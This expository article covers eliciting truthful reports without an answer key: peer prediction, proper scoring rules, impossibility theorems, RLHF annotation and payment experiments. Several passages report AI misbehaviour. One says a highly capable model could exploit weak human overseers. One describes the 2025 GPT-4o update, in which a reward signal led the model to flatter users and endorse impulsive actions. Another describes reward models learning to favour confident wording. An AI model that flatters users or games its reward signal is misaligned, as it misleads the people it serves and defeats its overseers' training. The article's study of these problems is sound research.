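# Eliciting private information from people and AI systems when the answers cannot be checked

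## The problem: rewarding answers that nobody can check

Information elicitation without verification is the problem of getting truthful answers from people or AI systems when the asker has no way to check them. Economists and computer scientists have worked on it since the early 2000s, with customer reviews, opinion surveys and volunteer science projects in mind. AI has added new cases. Companies pay annotators to label, rate or compare AI outputs. An annotator might read or only skim a long technical answer from an AI system before marking it as sound, and the company has no correct label to compare with that judgment. Similarly, a developer might ask a language model whether the code it just wrote has a hidden bug, and the model might say no. The developer could check every line, but asked the model to avoid doing that.

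In both cases, somebody will act on the answer, and perhaps pay or train the respondent based on it, without learning whether it was right. The usual proposal is to base the reward on what other respondents report. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 such schemes. Their usefulness depends on whether the reward tracks the respondent's belief, the truth, or only what other people are likely to say.

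### Signals, reports and equilibria

A respondent's signal is the private information they have observed or concluded, which the asker cannot see. Their report is what they tell the asker, and it may not match the signal. Ground truth is the correct answer, against which the asker could check the report if it were available. In this literature, a report is truthful if it matches the signal, even if it differs from the ground truth. Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, give the example of a hotel of high or low quality whose guests each experience good or bad service. A guest who happens to get bad service at a high-quality hotel and reports it is being truthful, but her report is misleading evidence about the hotel's quality.

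A mechanism consists of the questions asked and the rule that turns reports into payments or training rewards. The rule can use only what respondents report, because nobody else can observe their signals, but it can use answers to extra questions. Zhang and Chen mention that no scoring rule can truthfully elicit the variance of an uncertain quantity from a report of the variance alone, but a rule that scores reports of the mean and variance together can.

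When one person's pay depends on another person's report, the respondents are playing a game. The standard way to predict how they will play is the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no respondent can raise her expected reward, given her own signal, by changing only her own strategy. In a truthful equilibrium, everyone reports her signal. The same mechanism may also have an uninformative equilibrium, such as one where every annotator clicks "sound" without reading and nobody gains by being the only one to read. Respondents need beliefs about each other's signals to work out their expected rewards. Most of the theory assumes a common prior, meaning that all respondents start from the same beliefs about how signals are distributed and related.

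Lehmann argues that simply asking is not enough because forming an accurate judgement takes effort. In his model, the respondent cares only about the reward and not about what the asker does with the information. A flat fee is the same whether or not she makes the effort, so she won't make it. This is a harsh picture of people, many of whom do careful work for its own sake. It arguably fits a language model in training better, since training adjusts the model only toward whatever earns reward.

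### Three ways for the truth to be missing

Some questions are about subjective matters, such as a customer's satisfaction, a patient's pain or an annotator's preference between two poems. These exist only in the respondent's mind, so a truthful report is all that anyone could want. Even a truthful report may not be possible. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that the responses annotators give when developers train language models often represent no genuine preference. An annotator who has to choose between two answers will click on one of them whether or not she prefers it. If she has no preference, a better payment rule will not make her choice informative.

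In other cases someone could establish the fact, but doing so would cost too much to be worthwhile. Zhang and Chen give the example of volunteers who classify galaxies for a science website. Zhang (2013), in *Beyond the Bayesian Truth Serum*, an undergraduate thesis that led up to the joint paper, adds the example of how many hours an employee working from home has really worked. Delay has much the same effect as expense. Lehmann points to forecasts that nobody now alive will see resolved, and to the consequences of policies that governments decided against, which can never be observed. He also describes a manager who wants to know the risk that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter. A bankrupt firm pays no rewards, so an adviser who is paid after the quarter does best to report zero risk, whatever she thinks.

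The third obstacle is that the asker lacks the competence to settle the question, even with the time and money to try. This situation worries AI researchers most. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) observe in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* that strong supervision for difficult tasks is often unavailable, especially for the most capable models, and that a model better than people at most reasoning tasks could exploit its human overseers.

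Whether cost or competence prevents an answer from being checked depends on who is asking. An annotator may be unable to find a subtle error in a proof that a specialist could find in a morning. The annotator lacks the competence to check the proof, but the company could hire the specialist, so its obstacle is cost. An asker limited only by cost can still check a few answers, but if the asker lacks competence, even those checks are unreliable. The asker wants the respondent's belief for its own sake only when the question is subjective. Otherwise the asker wants the truth and uses the belief as evidence of it.

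### What an answer key makes possible

It helps to see how easy the problem becomes when the truth does turn up. Zhang's example is a weather forecast: whoever collected it can wait a day and reward the forecaster according to what happened. The tool for this is a proper scoring rule, which scores a stated probability against an outcome in such a way that stating one's real belief has the highest expected score. One such rule is the quadratic score,

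S(q, x) = 2q(x) − Σq²,

where q is the stated set of probabilities, q(x) is the probability it gave to the outcome x that occurred, and the sum runs over the squares of all the stated probabilities. (Up to a constant this is the Brier score, after the meteorologist who proposed it in 1950. Many statisticians flip the sign and minimize it as a loss.)

Take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 0.7. If she says 0.7, the sum of squares is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. She scores 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82 if it rains and 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02 if it stays dry, and her expected score is 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.58. Her alternatives look like this:

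| Stated chance of rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score at a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Hedging to 0.5 lowers her expected score by 0.08, and so does exaggerating to 0.9. In general, if she believes p and reports q, her expected score is 2Σpq − Σq², which equals Σp² − Σ(p − q)². Her report changes only the second term, the squared distance between her beliefs and her report, which is zero only when the two match.

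Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the forecaster received q(x), the probability she gave to the actual outcome. Her expected reward from stating a chance q of rain would be 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, which is largest at q = 1, so she would say that rain was certain. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this linear score intuitively appealing and show that it is improper.

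A proper scoring rule scores a forecaster's report against the truth in a way that rewards her for stating what she believes. Even if her belief is mistaken, she expects to score best by stating it, though over many forecasts she will earn less than a better-informed colleague. Lehmann stresses that when the truth is available, stating one's real belief is the best strategy whatever other respondents do, at least for someone who is indifferent to risk and cares only about the expected score. He concludes that nobody should use mechanisms built on other people's reports in such cases.

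The same tool works on language models. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to give an answer and state its confidence q that the answer was correct. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between q and that 1 or 0. If the model states its confidence accurately, an answer with probability p of being correct earns p² on average, so answers that are more likely to be correct always earn a higher average reward. With a logarithmic penalty, the model would sometimes do better to answer wrongly on purpose, because an answer certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, earns 0, while an answer with an even chance of being correct, given with a confidence of 0.5, earns about −0.19 on average.

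On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, training on correctness alone left an average gap of 0.37 between stated confidence and accuracy. The combined reward cut the gap to 0.03, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%. The improvement was smaller on question sets outside the training data, where the gap averaged 0.21, compared with 0.46 after training on correctness alone. These results depend on an answer key. Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions and marked each answer by comparing its text with the known correct one.

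Zhang and Chen remark that elicitation is "most challenging when it is most useful". The difficulty and most of the usefulness both come from not having the correct answer. An asker who can easily check an answer can find it directly and has little need to ask anyone. People mainly seek others' judgement when they cannot supply their own, and a scoring rule then has no correct answer to score against. Short-term forecasts are the main exception, because the asker needs the forecast before the outcome is known but can check it soon afterwards. That may be why proper scoring rules developed in meteorology.

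### The annotation example

An invented example illustrates the mechanisms with numbers. Suppose that 80% of an AI system's answers are sound. An annotator judges a sound answer to be sound with probability 0.9, and a flawed answer to be sound with probability 0.4, because flaws in long technical answers are easy to miss. Given whether an answer is sound or flawed, two annotators judge it independently, so one annotator's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely. Everybody knows these figures, which makes them the common prior.

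If 80% of answers are sound, and annotators judge 90% of the sound answers and 40% of the flawed ones to be sound, then they judge 80% of all answers sound (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80).

Now take an annotator who has judged an answer sound. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it really is sound is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9. A second annotator, her peer, will judge it sound with probability 0.9 if it is sound and 0.4 if it is not, so she expects agreement with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85. For an annotator who has judged the answer flawed, the probability that it is sound after all is 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4, and she expects her peer to say "sound" with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60. (The figures 0.9 and 0.4 each turn up in two roles only because "sound" judgements happen to be exactly as common as sound answers.)

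Counting pairs gives the same result. If two annotators each read the same 100 answers, the expected tallies are:

| | Second judges "sound" | Second judges "flawed" |
|---|---|---|
| First judges "sound" | 68 | 12 |
| First judges "flawed" | 12 | 8 |

Of the 80 answers the first annotator judged sound, the second also calls 68 (85%) sound. Of the 20 the first judged flawed, the second calls 12 (60%) sound.

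An answer is either sound or flawed. An annotator who has judged it sound puts the probability that it is sound at 0.9 and the probability that her peer will say "sound" at 0.85. With an answer key, the company could ask for her probability that the answer is sound, apply the quadratic score, and get 0.9. Without one, it can compare her report only with her peer's. That comparison carries some information because her expectation that the peer will say "sound" depends on what she saw. It is 0.85 if she judged the answer sound and 0.60 if she found a flaw. Theorists call this dependence stochastic relevance, and payment rules without an answer key require it. But an annotator who found a flaw still thinks her peer is more likely than not to say "sound".

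The company's problem could be harder in practice than in this example. Real annotators may share habits, such as trusting longer answers, and would then agree more often than if they judged only whether the answers were sound.

### How judgements become training rewards

Annotators' reports affect more than the answers they judge, because developers train models on them. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that can already follow instructions (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Annotators rank several of the model's outputs by some criterion, and the developer combines the rankings when more than one annotator has ranked the same output. The developer then uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any output, including outputs that no annotator has seen. Further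 training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring outputs. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes these steps and notes that some newer methods, which still depend on annotators, skip the reward model and train on the preferences directly. For mathematics and other domains where a program can check the answer, developers have a separate method that rewards answers verified as correct.

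Lambert calls the RLHF reward "at best a proxy objective" and warns that training can optimize a model too strongly for it. Whether label errors do damage depends largely on their pattern. Independent errors like those in the annotation example add noise, but sound answers are still labeled "sound" 90% of the time and flawed ones 40%, so a reward model with enough data will rank them in the right order. Systematic errors are worse. If the flawed answers that annotators miss tend to be confidently worded, the reward model will learn to score confident wording higher, and training will produce more of it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the related possibility that changes in an annotator's state during a session systematically distort labels, and that the distortion persists through the reward model into later training.

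OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case of this kind. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and one of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding such behaviour in check, and that user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable answers, had likely amplified the shift. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. The trial was unlikely to catch the fault because its measures included the same thumbs-up and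 thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the rollout.

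## What no payment rule can elicit

A company that cannot check its annotators' answers cannot elicit some of their private information, whatever it asks, however many people it asks and however it pays them. Payments can depend only on reports, so an annotator's signal affects what she expects to earn from a given report only by changing what she expects the others to report. If two signals lead her to expect the same reports from everyone else, no payment rule can give her a reason to report the two signals differently.

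### The condition every mechanism needs

Zhang and Chen turned this observation into a theorem. Let s and t be two different signals that a respondent might receive. Stochastic relevance requires that, for every respondent and every such pair,

Pr(everyone else's signals | s) ≠ Pr(everyone else's signals | t).

The condition holds if a participant's signal changes her beliefs about at least one other participant. Where it fails, by the theorem, no mechanism has a truthful equilibrium in which every participant expects to lose by misreporting.

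The proof starts with a mechanism that has a truthful equilibrium and a respondent whose beliefs about the others' signals are the same after signal s as after signal t. The others' reports depend on their signals, so her beliefs about their reports are also the same in both cases. Her payment depends only on her report and theirs, so any given report has the same expected payment after s as after t. In equilibrium, saying "t" after observing t earns at least as much as any other report. The same must then be true after s, so she can report "t" after observing s without lowering her expected payment.

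Even if the asker knows the whole prior and adds any number of extra questions, the best possible result is a tie between truth and misreport, which a flat fee already achieves. The theorem covers only questions whose truthful answers differ between s and t, so an asker who wants less detail can avoid it by asking a question that has the same truthful answer for both.

The annotation example meets the condition. An annotator expects a peer to say "sound" with probability 0.85 after judging an answer sound, and 0.60 after judging it flawed. A simple rule can use this gap. Suppose two annotators get 1 point each if both say "sound", 3 points each if both say "flawed", and nothing if they disagree. An annotator who judges the answer sound expects 0.85 points for saying "sound" and 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 for saying "flawed". If she judges it flawed, she expects 0.60 points for saying "sound" and 0.40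 × 3 = 1.20 for saying "flawed". In both cases she expects more points for telling the truth, provided her peer is truthful.

Suppose the company also wants to know whether the AI system copied its answer from an obscure thesis. Only one annotator has read the thesis and can tell. Copied answers are sound exactly as often as original ones, so before she judges soundness, she expects a peer to say "sound" with probability 0.80, whether or not she recognizes the text. The company offers her 1 point for "original" if the peer says "sound" and 3 points for "copied" if the peer says "flawed". She expects 0.80 points for "original" and 0.60 for "copied" in either case, so she always says "original". If "copied" earns 4 points instead of 3, she expects the same from both reports, and above 4 she always says "copied". No reward for "copied" makes her say it only when it is true. Asking the peers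 about copying would not help, since they could only guess.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on doing economic theory with language models, describes a recent failure of this kind. One of the methods it covers produced a scheme for eliciting honest grades, which an internal reviewer rejected because the statistic that determined each grader's score was independent of that grader's own signal. A constant report therefore did at least as well as an honest one.

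Zhang and Chen consider stochastic relevance a weak requirement that most real situations probably satisfy. They also show that it is sufficient when the asker knows the prior, because the asker can turn each report into a forecast of the others' reports and pay by a proper scoring rule. But a signal can satisfy the condition and still give very little incentive to report honestly. In the annotation example, a false report puts the forecast off by 0.25, which lowers the annotator's expected quadratic score by 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. If the signal moved her forecast by only one percentage point, lying would lower her expected score by 0.0002, and the company would have to multiply its payments by 625 to give her the same incentive.

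These results apply when respondents answer only one question. Asking them many similar questions gives the asker more answers to compare, but *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) notes that little was known about exactly when strictly truthful mechanisms exist in that setting.

### What the asker has to know

The rule of 1 point and 3 points works because the company chose the amounts to fit the prior. Suppose the developer improves the AI system until 95% of its answers are sound, while the annotators remain as accurate as before. An annotator who has found a flaw now expects her peer to say "sound" with probability 0.78. She expects 0.78 points for saying "sound" and only 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 for reporting the flaw, so truthful reporting is no longer an equilibrium.

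Raising the reward for matching "flawed" reports to 5 points would fix this, and 5 points would also have worked when 80% of answers were sound. But no single reward works for every share of sound answers. If 99% were sound, the reward would have to be at least 6.78 points to make reporting a flaw worthwhile. If 80% were sound, a reward of 5.67 points or more would tempt annotators to report flaws they had not found.

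Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, prove that if a mechanism's payments do not depend on the information structure (the prior, including who can observe what), then under some information structure it has no equilibrium in which truth is strictly best. A cleverer rule might work for more priors, but not for all of them. In their proof, one respondent is informed and the peers have learned nothing, so the peers' reports have the same distribution in every state of the world, whatever strategy they follow. The informed respondent's best report in one state is therefore a best report in every state, including at least one in which it is false.

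This case also violates stochastic relevance, so by Zhang and Chen's theorem even an asker who knew the information structure could not elicit the truth. Zhang and Chen also designed a mechanism that needs no knowledge of the prior, but it requires a condition slightly stronger than stochastic relevance. In 2014 they left open whether any mechanism that needs no such knowledge could work in every case that satisfies stochastic relevance.

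Waggoner and Chen also show that a truthful equilibrium is almost never the only one. If each respondent chooses from a finite list of reports, the mechanism also has an uninformative equilibrium. Without the signals, it is an ordinary game with finitely many moves, so it has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. That equilibrium carries over to the real mechanism, where respondents ignore their signals and none can gain by using her own because the others' reports are unrelated to it. Waggoner and Chen found no mechanism in the literature without such an equilibrium.

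### Swapped labels

Suppose every annotator swaps her labels, saying "flawed" when she has judged an answer sound and "sound" when she has judged it flawed. Out of 100 answers, both members of a pair will say "flawed" for 68 and "sound" for 8, and they will disagree about 24. Truthful annotators would produce exactly the same tallies if the rates of the two judgments were reversed, so that they judged 80% of the answers flawed. In both cases, an annotator who has just said "flawed" expects her peer to say the same with probability 0.85. A company that does not know which case it faces has to pay the two groups identically.

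Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that this applies to any consistent relabelling, with any number of labels. If truthful reporting is a strict equilibrium for every prior in the broad class they consider, so is the relabelled version. Truthful reporting also cannot always pay more than the relabelled version. To see why with two labels, let T be the total expected payment for truth in the real world and M the total for truth in the mirror world. Swapping the labels earns M in the real world and T in the mirror world. Truth would pay strictly more in both worlds only if T exceeded M and M exceeded T, which is impossible.

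Knowing the prior helps, because a company that expects about 80 "sound" judgements in 100 will be suspicious if it receives 20. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that, with two signals, an adjusted form of peer prediction can generally make truth-telling pay more than any other equilibrium. That mechanism needs the prior, and the prior doesn't help if the two judgements are equally common, because swapping them then leaves the expected tallies unchanged.

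Kong and Schoenebeck regard such collusion as unnatural and risky because it takes extreme coordination. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) finds the same equilibrium in its own mechanism and calls coordination on it exceedingly unlikely. That seems right for deliberate collusion, but an ambiguous form could have the same effect by accident if every annotator took 1 on a five-point scale to mean "best" when the company meant "worst". One answer of known quality would reveal the mistake. Without one, the mechanism can still reward annotators for reporting what they saw, but the company has to assume that they interpret the form as it does.

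### The sole expert

Waggoner and Chen describe the informed respondent in their proof as an expert among laypeople, and conclude that expert knowledge is what makes elicitation without verification difficult. An asker gains most from a respondent who knows something nobody else does. But if that knowledge doesn't help the respondent predict other people's reports, she can expect no extra reward for revealing it.

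Her position is worse when the asker pays for agreement and she expects the others to be wrong. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, ask which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida. Experts know it is Maine, but they also know what most people will guess, so an expert paid for matching a random peer will say Florida.

Waggoner and Chen give an example in which two respondents don't report the truth even when both know it. A hidden shape is a star with probability 0.40 and a triangle with probability 0.60. The respondents earn a point if they name the same shape. The first can see the shape. The second recognizes only certain triangles, which appear with probability 0.25. The rest of the time she can't tell, and a star is slightly more likely (0.40 / 0.75 = 0.53), so her honest guess is "star".

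When the first respondent sees a triangle, she works out that the second will say "star" with probability 0.35 / 0.60 = 0.58, so she says "star" too. The second then does best to say "star" every time, even when she has recognized a triangle. A quarter of the time, both respondents know that the shape is a triangle and both call it a star. Waggoner and Chen don't claim that people reason this way, but they prove that payment for agreement can support an equilibrium in which respondents give the best answer based on their common knowledge, meaning what they all know, all know that they all know, and so on. They suggest that a panel made up only of experts could therefore do well on questions whose answers are common knowledge in the field.

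Even when an expert reports honestly, a short answer may leave out most of what she knows. Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective intelligence in science*, describe a hypothesis H with two rivals, A and B, each of the three having a prior probability of one third. One expert has ruled out A and another has ruled out B. Each honestly gives H a probability of one half, although their combined findings prove it. Publishing the answers and repeating the survey may not help. If the experts wrongly assume that both findings come from the same source, they stay at one half. If they assume that their findings eliminate different rivals, they converge on 1. Under one intermediate assumption about the overlap, they settle at about 0.69.

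Osipov and Osipov propose a play-money prediction market on a claim H, with a chat for traders. When trading ends, a random draw decides which side wins, with H's chance of winning equal to the final price. They argue that such a market can easily be brought to an equilibrium in which experts post what they know in the chat and trade as if the truth of H would decide the outcome. An expert who buys shares in H and then posts her evidence profits if the evidence raises the price. This gives her a reason to reveal a proof or a data set that the other traders can assess for themselves. The incentive is probably much weaker for an expert who can offer only her trained judgement, because the price will rise only if the others take her word for it.

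### Paying a minority of experts

In their mechanism for rewarding expertise, Kong and Schoenebeck assume that people with more expertise know what people with less will believe. A geographer knows that most people will say Florida, and a teacher who has read an essay closely can guess what grade someone would give it after a quick look at the grammar. Each respondent reports her own judgement and, optionally, the judgements that less careful or less expert respondents would make. The mechanism pays her mainly for what her judgement adds to theirs.

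Their worked example has ten graders and an essay with three features: length, writing style and quality. Good writing and good quality go together 80% of the time, while length is unrelated to either. Graders perceive length perfectly, get the writing right 90% of the time and the quality right 70% of the time. Kong and Schoenebeck measure how much one grader's signals reveal about another's by their mutual information, which is zero when the signals are unrelated:

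| What the grader examines | Information about all of a peer's signals | Information about the peer's quality signal, beyond length and writing |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.6931 | 0 |
| Length and writing | 0.9190 | 0.0041 |
| Length, writing and quality | 0.9305 | 0.0115 |

A grader who never considers quality still captures almost 99% of the total information. If the asker pays for the total, the grader has almost no reason to judge quality, which is the difficult part. In the last column, careful graders provide 2.8 times as much information as those who assess only the writing, so the mechanism bases most of the payment on that column.

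This makes the weights very uneven. Two of the ten graders can judge quality with 5 units of effort, and the other eight would need 10. The cheapest payments that persuade the two to do it give length a weight close to zero, writing 0.56 and quality about 424. The large weight on quality also magnifies errors. If the asker's estimate of the quality information were off by 0.01, a grader's pay would change by about 4.2, when the whole fee is about 5. Kong and Schoenebeck assume that graders care only about average pay, so these errors would not bother them, but they might bother real graders.

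The scheme also needs at least two respondents at the highest level of expertise. As stochastic relevance would suggest, the asker can reward an expert's special knowledge only by comparing it with another expert's, so the scheme cannot elicit that knowledge from an expert who has no equal. If a second annotator had read the thesis, the first could expect her to recognize the same passages, and the company could pay them for matching.

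Comparing experts' advice may also affect what they choose to learn. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (2021) studies experts who care about the decision itself, and finds that comparing their advice cannot expose misleading claims when their information is uncorrelated. When the experts can choose what to investigate, their best equilibrium is one in which their investigations are perfectly correlated, because this makes their advice credible. The decision-maker can also benefit, but the experts have then all learned the same thing.

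Kong and Schoenebeck's key assumption can also fail. Less expert respondents could agree to base their reports on something irrelevant, such as the third letter of the third word, and the experts could not predict those reports. One version of the mechanism requires everyone to know in advance which judgements count as more expert, and the analysis of another assumes infinitely many tasks. Kong and Schoenebeck left experiments with real people to future work, but suggested starting with a simple design in which some graders get 15 seconds per essay and the rest are paid for what they add to the 15-second grades.

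## Scoring one report against another: peer prediction

The simplest way to reward answers without an answer key is to reward each one that matches someone else's, which theorists call output agreement. Its best-known use is the ESP Game, in which two players see the same image, independently type words that describe it, and score when both have typed the same word. Waggoner and Chen report that the game had collected labels for more than 100 million images by 2013.

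The game works because its designers wanted labels that most people would give. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx types only "lynx", like the expert who says Florida.

### Paying for agreement

In the annotation example, rewarding agreement does more harm. If the company gives an annotator 1 point whenever her label matches a peer's, an annotator who has judged an answer flawed expects an honest peer to say "flawed" with probability 0.40. She therefore expects 0.40 points for telling the truth and 0.60 for saying "sound". An annotator who has judged the answer sound expects 0.85 points for saying so. Both do best to say "sound", so the company never learns about the flaws.

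Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, describe the same problem on eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one. If the site rewards her for agreeing with other buyers, she will hide her complaint.

Output agreement can still work for some questions. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) proves that it has a truthful equilibrium if every respondent thinks her own observation is also the single most likely one for her peer. Two people who count the customers in the same restaurant at the same time probably meet this condition. The annotator who found a flaw does not, because she thinks her peer probably missed it.

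The choice of peer matters too. Lehmann describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people recruited online made ten forecasts each. Some received a flat fee, some earned more for being closer to the truth, and some earned more for being closer to the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Paying people to match the superforecasters produced significantly better forecasts than the flat fee, and nearly as good as paying for accuracy. Lehmann points out that the participants may have assumed that the superforecasters would be close to the truth. If so, the superforecasters provided something like an answer key, which ordinary annotators cannot provide for each other.

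### Scoring the belief behind a report

Miller and colleagues designed a payment rule that doesn't penalize unusual observations. The company has to know the prior, including how often annotators make mistakes. When an annotator submits a label, the company works out what someone with that signal would expect a peer to say. It then scores this expectation with a proper scoring rule, using one peer's actual report as the outcome. The annotator doesn't have to state or calculate any probabilities, but she has to trust the company to calculate them correctly.

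In the annotation example, the label "sound" implies a belief of 0.85 that the peer will say "sound", and the label "flawed" implies a belief of 0.60. The quadratic score turns these beliefs into the following payments:

| Annotator's report | Implied chance that the peer says "sound" | Score if the peer says "sound" | Score if the peer says "flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sound" | 0.85 | 0.955 | −0.445 |
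| "Flawed" | 0.60 | 0.680 | 0.280 |

An annotator who has found a flaw expects a score of 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.52 for reporting it. If she says "sound" instead, she expects 0.6 × 0.955 − 0.4 × 0.445 = 0.395. An annotator who has judged the answer sound expects 0.745 if she says so and 0.62 if she reports a flaw.

She gains 0.125 by being honest in both cases, which is the squared distance between the two beliefs, as calculated earlier. Miller and colleagues prove that any strictly proper scoring rule makes truthful reporting a strict equilibrium, as long as signals are stochastically relevant. The proof requires the peer to be honest, because only then does the peer's report reveal what the peer observed.

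With two possible labels, the method is equivalent to output agreement with a higher payment for matching on the rarer label, even though a "flawed" report earns more when the peer disagrees than when the peer agrees. The company can add or subtract any amount that depends only on the peer's report without changing which label is best for the annotator. If it subtracts 0.68 when the peer says "sound" and adds 0.445 when the peer says "flawed", the annotator earns nothing for a mismatch, 0.275 for a match on "sound" and 0.725 for a match on "flawed". The ratio between the two match payments is about 2.6, compared with 3 in the earlier rule of 1 point and 3 points.

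The rule gives annotators much less reason to read the answers than to report honestly once they have read them. Someone who says "sound" every time without reading earns an average of 0.8 × 0.955 − 0.2 × 0.445 = 0.675 per answer if her peers are honest. Reading and reporting honestly earns 0.70, only 0.025 more. Miller and colleagues suggest multiplying the scores until the gain from reading covers the cost of the effort. If reading an answer takes a dollar's worth of an annotator's time, the company has to pay at least $40 per point. A "sound" label would then earn $56 more when the peer agrees than when the peer disagrees. Such a gamble might worry annotators, but the basic model leaves this out because it assumes that people care only about their average pay.

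### When everyone gives the same answer

The method's main defect appears when annotators stop expecting each other to be honest. If everyone always says "sound", each earns 0.955 per answer, while honest annotators earn 0.70 on average (0.8 × 0.745 + 0.2 × 0.52). An annotator who says "flawed" when her peers all say "sound" earns 0.68, so nobody gains by deviating alone. Always saying "sound" also saves the effort of reading. Always saying "flawed" is an equilibrium too, but each annotator then earns only 0.28.

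If there are two possible labels and each payment depends on one peer's report, changing the payment amounts cannot remove the temptation for everyone to agree on one label. For honesty to be an equilibrium, matching the peer has to pay at least as much as not matching, whichever label the peer chose. An honest annotator's average pay is therefore no higher than a weighted average of the two payments for a match, which cannot exceed the higher of the two. If everyone reports the label with the higher payment, they all receive that payment every time.

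Miller and colleagues thought people would probably settle on honesty anyway, because they have few chances to communicate and many prefer to tell the truth. Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings changed the payments instead, showing in 2009 that a company with at least four respondents can compare each report with all the others and pay the most for agreeing with most of them, but not all. Complete agreement then pays less than honesty or is no longer an equilibrium.

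### The trick-or-treat experiment

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested both ideas on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants played children visiting a randomly chosen house on Halloween. One type of house gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other type 70% of the time, with gummy bears the rest of the time. Each child secretly received a sweet from the same house and told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid each child between $0.10 and $1.50, depending on the child's claim and the others' claims.

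The instructions explained that players could claim either sweet and that the clown could not check. The same three or four players stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. They could not talk, but they saw a summary of each other's earlier claims. Each player took home a dollar plus their average payment per round. Gao and colleagues ran just over 100 games under each of four payment rules, and had 411 other people play alone for a flat $0.90 per round:

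| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, with more for matching on M&M's | $0.91 | $1.50 (M&M's) or $1.20 (gummy bears) | About 46% of games ended with everyone claiming M&M's |
| One peer, with equal pay for either match | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% of games ended with everyone claiming gummy bears |
| Three peers, where unanimity is not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game became truthful, and over half the players claimed almost at random |
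| Three peers, where unanimity pays little | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game became truthful, and fewer than 2% became unanimous |
| Flat fee | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two thirds of players were honest in every round |

Under the two rules with one peer, at most about 5% of games ended with everyone reporting honestly. The rules based on Jurca and Faltings's work prevented unanimity but did not lead players to report honestly. In the version where unanimity paid little, players earned $0.57 on average, more than the $0.50 they would have earned if everyone had been honest.

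The second rule, output agreement, had the most worrying result for annotation. Claiming M&M's paid the same as claiming gummy bears, but players settled on gummy bears. Several explained afterwards that they had noticed other players were more likely to receive them, even though only 55% of the sweets were gummy bears. In the annotation example, honest annotators say "sound" 80% of the time, so "sound" is a much more obvious choice.

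Other features of the experiment put peer prediction at a disadvantage. The players already knew which sweet they had, so an honest answer took no effort, and those on a flat fee had nothing to gain by lying. Players also stayed in the same group, so they had time to learn each other's habits. Gao and colleagues suggest using new groups in every round and expect peer prediction to be more useful when honest answers take more work than strategic ones.

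### When honest answers take effort

In *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) tested a simpler payment rule on tasks that do take work. The asker announces the share of "yes" answers that people expect. Anyone who answers "yes" receives the actual share minus the announced share, and anyone who answers "no" receives the reverse. In the annotation example, the announced share of "sound" answers would be 0.80. An annotator who has judged the answer sound expects 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05 for saying so, and one who has found a flaw expects 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 for reporting it. Lying turns these expected gains into expected losses, and answering without reading earns nothing on average if the others are honest.

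In their first experiment, 210 American students had to choose which of two boxes of coloured balls the computer had picked. They could see a ball from the right box if they first counted the zeros in a grid of digits. Compared with a flat fee, peer betting made them 14 to 16 percentage points more likely to do the counting, and paying for correct choices made them 23 points more likely. Students who had seen a ball usually chose the box it suggested, however they were paid. The bets seem to have increased effort, while most people were honest even for a flat fee, as they had been in the Halloween game. The students also did not play repeated rounds with a fixed group.

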